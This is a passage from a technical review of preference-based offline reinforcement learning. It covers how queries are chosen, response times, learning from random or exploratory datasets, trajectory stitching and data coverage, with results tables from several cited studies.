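A pair can also be hard to judge because the clips differ in several ways at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, keep the pair unchanged and tell the person judging it which difference to consider. Their robot learns to carry a cup of coffee without getting too close to a laptop or a person. It starts from a few demonstrations, which may show clearly that the laptop matters but not how far the robot should stay from the person.

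The method uses this uncertainty twice. First, it discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about the uncertain features, so that information gain favours clips that differ in those features. Second, it tells the person which features to focus on. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the choice model becomes

P(person prefers A) = exp(Σ βᵢwᵢAᵢ) / (exp(Σ βᵢwᵢAᵢ) + exp(Σ βᵢwᵢBᵢ)),

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are its totals in the two clips, and βᵢ describes how much attention the person pays to it. The method sets βᵢ to zero for every feature outside the instruction.

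Without that change, the computer would interpret the answers incorrectly. For example, if someone is told to consider only distance from the person and then chooses a path that passes over the laptop, the ordinary model treats the choice as evidence that the laptop matters little.

In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and the instructions each led to better rewards after 10 queries per task, and they worked best together. The instructions also made the queries easier and reduced the participants' workload. But participants did not reliably prefer having them, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

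The limitation that participant identified also appeared in simulations. When one feature was uncertain, rewards learned with instructions improved over the first few queries and then got worse, because the answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but they have not yet tested this.

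The participants' task was also simpler than OPRL's in that the robot had a list of named features. A neural network that scores raw states has no such list, so a query can't show people which feature the network is uncertain about. Researchers can still give general instructions, as they did for hammering, but they must then decide in advance what should matter.

### Whether easy queries teach less

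An obvious objection to easy queries is that their answers are predictable. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives this a mathematical form. When a computer estimates preferences from choices alone, each query counts in proportion to the variance of the choice. If P is the chance of the more likely answer, this is proportional to

4P(1 − P),

which is 1 when P is 0.5, 0.19 when P is 0.95 and 0.04 when P is 0.99. Like error-free answers, such predictable choices show which option the person prefers but very little about how strongly.

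However, a query can be easy for a person to answer even when the reward models disagree about it, with half confidently predicting that the person will prefer one clip and half the other. Such pairs should be most common at the start, when the models have learned from few answers. Once the models agree about the clear pairs, most of the remaining uncertainty concerns close ones, so it is harder to find queries that are both easy and informative. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, choosing queries by information gain reduced wrong answers most among the early queries, which fits this account.

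Mu and colleagues tested the objection by replacing CLARIFY's selection rule with one that picks only the pairs predicted to be clearest. Selecting for clarity alone lowered the final score from 77.5 to 61.3 on a dial-turning task and from 68.0 to 48.6 on a sweeping task. They suggest that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another. But the replacement rule also seems to ignore disagreement between the models, so the models may already have predicted many of the answers correctly.

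Wu and colleagues separated the two factors on the drawer task, using a program that imitates the mistakes and refusals of vision-language models.

| How the queries were chosen | Success halfway through training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Information gain | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| Chance of getting an answer | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Product of the two | 58.4% | 80.7% |

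Here, choosing only easy queries worked far better than choosing only informative ones. Combining both criteria worked best, though its 11-point lead at the end of training is uncertain because scores varied widely between runs. Its much larger lead halfway through training is better evidence that informativeness still matters when the labeller can answer the queries.

Choosing easy queries probably mattered more in this experiment than it would for most fixed datasets. The robot was learning from its own attempts, and each clip was a single image, so many early pairs showed two equally aimless movements. A dataset that mixes good and bad behaviour already contains more pairs in which one clip is clearly better.

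Response times could provide some of the information that answers to easy queries lack. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses a psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when their preference is stronger. With a threshold of 1, a person who values one option 3 units above another chooses it 99.8% of the time and takes 0.33 units of time on average. If the difference is 6, the probability of choosing it barely changes, but the average time falls by about half, to 0.17.

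Simulations based on three datasets of human choices identified the preferred option more reliably when they used response times, but those choices did not involve robot clips. A person comparing clips must watch them first and may decide halfway through or replay them, so the computer would need to separate viewing time from decision time.

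## Why random data can be enough

In 2021, Shin and colleagues concluded that preferences can teach an agent what a person wants "even from random datasets". In one of their examples, a simulated ball learned to circle a maze from recordings in which it had never completed a circle. But people use "random" for three kinds of recordings, and some are much easier to learn from than others.

In some recordings, the agent picks every action at random, so it mostly moves back and forth near its starting point. If it steps left or right along a corridor with equal probability, it will typically be only about 10 steps from its start after 100 steps, because this distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

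Other datasets, such as those in Maze2D, record an agent travelling skillfully to random goals, so it can move steadily down a corridor for 100 steps.

"Random" can also refer to a mixture of policies or tasks, in which each recording may have had a clear purpose. Shin and colleagues' problem definition for OPRL allows all three.

### New behaviours from old recordings

The ball learned to circle an open maze from recordings of it moving between random points on a five-by-three grid. One of the paper's authors compared pairs of clips, favouring counter-clockwise movement, and the resulting policy circled the maze indefinitely. All six participants in the pilot study taught the ball nearly the same orbit. Shin and colleagues also used the recordings to train policies that circled clockwise, stayed near the top, or traced a Z or a digital 2.

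A second demonstration used the larger maze with a forbidden region in the middle. After 25 queries selected by disagreement, the policy reached the goal by a longer route that avoided the region.

The evidence for both demonstrations is drawings of the paths. Shin and colleagues don't report how often the ball entered the forbidden region, or whether random queries would have worked as well. They say that an author judged the queries for the counter-clockwise orbit, but it is unclear who or what answered them for the other behaviours.

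In the third demonstration, Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of random actions in CartPole, the pole-and-cart task. Each trajectory lasted 200 steps, and they kept recording even if the pole fell or the cart left the visible track. They then trained policies to balance the pole or to spin it in either direction. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, on which each behaviour occurred while the cart was in view.

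| Behaviour | Random recordings | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Spinning counter-clockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

The only baseline is the recorded behaviour. This is a useful comparison because AWR would copy that behaviour if every reward were zero. But we would also need a policy trained on a known reward to tell what score was possible, and a run using random queries to tell whether selection helped.

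The spinning scores count every step on which the pole turns the right way, so a policy that kept the cart in view and let the pole swing back and forth would score about 100 in each direction. The counter-clockwise policy scored far above this baseline, but the clockwise policy exceeded it by only 28 steps. The two tasks are mirror images and the recordings contain almost equal amounts of each, so the gap between the policies probably comes from the training or the answers to the preference queries. The reported standard errors, 0.1 and 1.4 steps, are much too small to reflect this variation.

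For recordings like these to be enough, five things have to be true:

1. A comparison needs contrast between clips, not good behaviour.
2. Random data contain short fragments of the wanted behaviour.
3. A reward learned from fragments generalises to other states.
4. Offline reinforcement learning can stitch fragments together.
5. The data cover the transitions that the wanted policy needs.

### Contrast instead of good behaviour

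A reward model learns from the difference between two partial returns, so it can learn from a pair of clips that are both bad. If the partial returns are −40 and −43, the Bradley-Terry model gives the first clip a 95% chance of being preferred, exactly as it would for returns of 43 and 40. Someone who wants a balanced pole can prefer a clip where the pole briefly swings upright over one where it hangs still.

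Perfect recordings can be worse for learning a reward. If every recording shows the same states in the same order, then R(A) − R(B) = 0 under every possible reward function, and the person's answer is random. Pace and colleagues saw this problem in their five-state environment when they varied the recording policy from optimal to very poor. Learning needed the fewest answers when the recordings were close to optimal, but fully optimal recordings without variety made the reward difficult to learn. The reward model was most accurate with recordings of intermediate quality, which were the most diverse.

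If we knew the recordings were optimal, we could copy them and skip the queries. Variety matters when we don't know this, or when the person wants something the recordings don't show.

The two clips also have to differ in something the person cares about. Recordings of a robot arm waving in the air may be diverse, but if the arm never touches a cup, the person's choice between two clips can't show how they want it to handle the cup. Random actions may also produce many pairs of equally aimless clips, which people find hard to judge.

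### How common the fragments are

Suppose an agent has four equally likely actions, such as moving up, down, left or right. The chance that a given four-step sequence starts at any particular step is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, so in a million steps it starts at about 3,900 places. A given ten-step sequence starts at about one place. For a given 100-step sequence, the expected number is

1,000,000 / 4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵⁵,

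so it almost surely never occurs. This is why OPRL asks about short segments. A person could wait forever for a clip of the whole behaviour, but a random recording already contains thousands of copies of any four-step piece.

Useful behaviour is more common than any single sequence of actions that produces it, because different sequences can have the same result. In open space, an agent can move four squares right and two squares up in 15 different orders. In a million random steps, each order appears about 240 times, and all 15 together appear about 3,700 times.

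However, a sequence of actions only helps if the agent takes it in the right place. If the agent needs a four-step sequence to get through a doorway and spends one step in 1,000 there, only about four of the 3,900 occurrences will be useful.

Fragments also become much rarer as the body gets more complicated. Suppose a robot has six joints, and each must move in the correct one of two directions at every step. A random step has a 1/64 chance of being correct, so four correct steps in a row are expected only 0.06 times in a million steps.

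CartPole suits random data because the agent controls a single cart. Its random recordings contain about 23,000 balanced steps. Travel to random goals in a maze is even more suitable, since one trip along the edge can cover a large part of an orbit.

### Generalising from fragments

The orbit is easy to learn from fragments because a single state shows whether the ball is moving the right way. Let x and y be the ball's position relative to the centre of the maze, and let v_x and v_y be its velocity. The quantity

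x v_y − y v_x

is positive when the ball moves counter-clockwise around the centre and negative when it moves clockwise. A reward model that learned something like this from quarter-turns would also give a high total reward to a complete orbit, even though nobody had ever judged one. It can do so only because the state includes velocity. From position alone, it couldn't distinguish the two directions.

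Balancing a pole is similar. A pole that has been upright for 100 steps can be in the same state as one slowly passing through the upright position. In both tasks, the wanted behaviour consists mostly of states that already appear in the random data, but in a new order or for a longer time, so the reward model doesn't have to generalise very far.

A reward that depends only on the current state can't express some preferences, such as "visit the kitchen, then the bedroom", unless the state records whether the agent has already visited the kitchen. Short clips make this worse because a person may never see both visits in one clip.

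Other behaviours require states that random data don't contain. In random recordings of HalfCheetah, the robot twitches, so a reward model learns from tiny differences in speed and has to generalize to fast running. High accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence that it can do so if those pairs also show twitching.

### Stitching fragments together

Many offline algorithms stitch by passing value backwards along recorded transitions. They estimate

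value of an action = reward + γ × value of the best action in the next state.

Suppose one recording goes from A to B and then turns away, while another passes through B and continues to C. Reaching C gives a reward of 1, each leg takes 10 steps, and γ is 0.99. The second recording gives B a value of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Combining this with the first recording gives A a value of 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, even though no recording goes from A to C. A policy that follows these values will go from A through B to C.

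The form of AWR described earlier uses only the return within each recording. The recording that left A never reached C, so AWR gives no extra weight to heading from A towards B.

This matters less for the orbit because the ball earns its reward at every step. Copying the counter-clockwise movements recorded at each place is nearly enough for the policy to produce a complete orbit. The orbit, though impressive to look at, is therefore a milder test of stitching than a task whose only reward comes at the end.

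The choice of algorithm can make a large difference on random data. Shin and colleagues trained policies with four algorithms on random and medium HalfCheetah recordings, using the true reward. BCQ and BEAR keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. A random policy scores −286.

| Algorithm | Random recordings | Medium recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AWR | 11.0 | 4,096.0 |
| BCQ | −0.6 | 3,057.7 |
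| BEAR | 0.8 | 5,260.9 |
| CQL | 3,140.7 | 5,546.9 |

When trained on random recordings, three of the four algorithms scored near zero even though they had the true reward, probably because staying close to random behaviour leaves little room for improvement. CQL did far better, so the recordings must have contained much more useful information than the other three extracted.

OPRL's best normalised score on HalfCheetah-random was 113.7, slightly above what AWR achieved with the true reward. The learned reward was therefore as good as the true one for this purpose, but the score converts to only about 52 points on the scale in the table, which means the robot was still far from running well.

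In *OGBench*, a collection of tasks in which an agent must reach a given goal, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) distinguish ordinary stitching from what they call goal stitching. Ordinary stitching improves on poor recordings, while goal stitching joins the start of one trajectory to the end of another to reach new goals, which is useful even when every recording is perfect.

Some of the benchmark's maze datasets are a hard test of this. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) describes datasets in which each recorded trip covers at most 4 blocks, while the distance from start to goal in the largest maze can be up to 30. An agent would have to combine at least eight trips to cover the longest routes. If each of the seven joins independently succeeded 90% of the time, the agent would reach the goal only 48% of the time.

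Joins can fail because two recordings rarely pass through exactly the same state. The network has to treat similar states as interchangeable, and sometimes they aren't. If the ball passes B moving left in one recording and right in another, it has to brake and turn before switching between them. The benchmark also includes noisier recordings in which the agent picks a new random direction every 10 steps. These cover the maze well, but the same paper suggests they may be even harder to learn from.

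### Covering the necessary transitions

Stitching can rearrange recorded transitions but can't supply missing ones, so coverage is the most demanding of the five conditions. It gets harder to meet as states contain more numbers. If we divide the range of each number into 10 intervals, a maze state, which has four numbers, has 10,000 possible combinations, and a million recorded steps provide an average of 100 steps per combination. HalfCheetah's 17 numbers give 10¹⁷ combinations, and a million steps can visit at most one in 100 billion of them.

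Real movement uses only a small fraction of those combinations, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. Still, the orbit, the forbidden region and CartPole all involve states that four numbers can describe, so they are weak evidence that random data would be enough for a complicated robot.

Poor coverage also increases the number of answers needed. In Pace and colleagues' analysis, this number grows in proportion to

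1 / (ε − ε_T)²,

where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the optimal policy and ε_T is, as before, the part caused by errors in the learned environment. If the acceptable shortfall is 20 points and environment errors cost 10, the remaining margin is 10. If they cost 15, the margin is 5 and the method needs about four times as many answers. Once environment errors use up all 20 points, more answers won't help, unless mistakes about the reward and the environment happen to cancel.

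The Sim-OPRL experiments support this. In the five-state environment, both Sim-OPRL and selecting uncertain recorded pairs needed more answers when the dataset was smaller. On HalfCheetah, the count of answers needed was repeated with better "medium-expert" recordings, which mix medium and expert behaviour.

| HalfCheetah recordings | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 108 | 71 | 50 |
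| Medium | 63 | 49 | 36 |
| Medium-expert | 47 | 45 | 30 |

Selecting uncertain pairs meant that 37 fewer answers were needed on the random recordings, but only 2 fewer on the medium-expert ones. With the number of answers fixed at 30, it raised the score from 17 to 47 on random recordings and from 57 to 72 on medium-expert recordings. Selecting pairs this way therefore seems most useful when the recordings are poor, although the best policies came from the better recordings.

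Pace and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the quality of the learned environment. Another possibility is that the reward matters less when the recordings are good, as it did when AWR learned from medium HalfCheetah recordings with a trivial reward. Running their algorithm with a trivial reward on each dataset would help separate these explanations.

### Recordings made by exploration

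An agent can collect data with better coverage without knowing the task in advance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts offline learning, where the policy that collected the data has already fixed the coverage, with reward-free exploration, where an agent deliberately collects data with broad coverage before anyone chooses a reward.

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested whether such recordings could serve tasks chosen afterwards. They collected data with nine methods. One took random actions, and the other eight sought out surprising states, broad coverage or distinct skills. Each method collected a million steps without a reward. They then labelled the recordings with each task's reward function and trained policies offline. This resembles the last two steps of OPRL with a perfect reward model, so it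 tests stitching and coverage but not learning from preferences.

A simulated two-legged walker nearly mastered standing and walking, and made progress on running, using a single set of exploratory recordings. Data from random actions gave much weaker results on these tasks. But when a robot arm had to reach a target, random actions worked best. The exploration methods had driven the arm outside its workspace, while random actions kept the hand nearer to where it started. Broad coverage helps only if it includes the part of the environment where the task takes place.

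Yarats and colleagues also compared exploratory recordings with those of an agent that was learning to stand. Policies trained on the exploratory recordings scored 106% higher on average across standing, walking, running and flipping. A dataset in which a quarter of the recordings were exploratory did nearly as well on new tasks as an entirely exploratory one. Someone who already has recordings of a single task may therefore gain more by adding some exploratory recordings than by collecting more of the same.

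An ordinary algorithm without special protection against overrated actions usually beat the offline algorithms on exploratory data. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse recordings make stitching easier and leave the algorithm fewer gaps to fill with guesses. This fits the HalfCheetah results, where staying close to random behaviour seems to have held back three of the four algorithms.

*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the datasets for its main experiments, and also samples just 100,000 transitions from each to test the effect of limited coverage.

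More recent evidence shows how quickly random actions can become inadequate. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) trained policies offline to reach goals in small grid worlds. They compared random actions with several exploration methods, including CIC, which learns a set of distinct skills, and their own method, ROVER, which trains one policy to spread its time across everything it can reach. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. The table shows average scores for policies trained with CQL. In the five-room world, a score of −300 means the agent never reached the goal.

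| Source of the recordings | Two rooms, goal in room 2 | Five rooms, goal in room 2 | Five rooms, goal in room 4 | Five rooms, goal in room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −35 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| CIC | −17 | −11 | −21 | −300 |
| ROVER | −17 | −11 | −21 | −26 |

Random recordings were enough to reach a goal in the first room. They usually worked for the second room of the two-room world too. The average score there was −35, which is what five runs of 17 steps and two failed runs at −80 each would give. In the five-room world, they failed for every goal, even though the world has only 109 squares and ROVER's recordings led to a policy that reached the farthest goal in 26 steps.

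CIC and ROVER visited similar areas, but ROVER's recordings contained more steps near the start and in the corridors. Pratticò and colleagues think that CQL benefits from repeated chains of transitions from the start to the goal and doesn't need even coverage. When they used an algorithm without offline safeguards, however, CIC's recordings gave better results than ROVER's for the farthest goals. They designed both ROVER and the grid worlds, so the failure of random actions is more convincing than ROVER's lead over other exploration methods.

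*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that running a highly exploratory algorithm in a real setting may be expensive, slow or dangerous, so real datasets are likely to be smaller and less varied than the ones from these simulations. Collecting exploratory data also requires running an untrained agent, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

### A task that random data can't teach

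Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer, pick up a block, put it inside and close the drawer, but the recordings show only random joint movements. If the arm opened the drawer by chance in one recording out of 1,000, and each later stage had the same chance of following the one before, all four stages would occur in one recording out of a trillion.

With stitching, the agent can learn a task without a recording of the whole task, but it still needs a recording of each stage. To learn to put the block in the drawer, it needs transitions that start with the drawer open and the block in its grip. Under these assumptions, only one recording in a million includes that situation.

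If the drawer never opens in the dataset, selecting better queries can't solve the problem. No clip shows a block inside the drawer, so the person can't express a preference for that outcome by comparing clips. Even if the reward model gave it a high reward, the policy would have no recorded way to reach it. Sim-OPRL can't help either, because its environment model is learned from data in which the drawer never opens.

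The task becomes much more feasible if the recordings show skilled movements in a random order. The arm might open a drawer in one recording and move a block in another, so the data is closer to travel between random goals than to random action. Park and colleagues describe an agent that learns to move two objects in succession from recordings in which it moves only one. Their longest puzzles combine up to 24 such movements. This is still difficult, and they deliberately included tasks on which the best existing method succeeds only 20% to 30% of the time.

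Another option is to start some recordings with the drawer already open or the block already in the gripper, so that random actions might complete the later stages. A few competent demonstrations could serve the same purpose. Even the deliberately poor robot-arm recordings that Yang and colleagues made for OPRIDE come from a controller written for the task.
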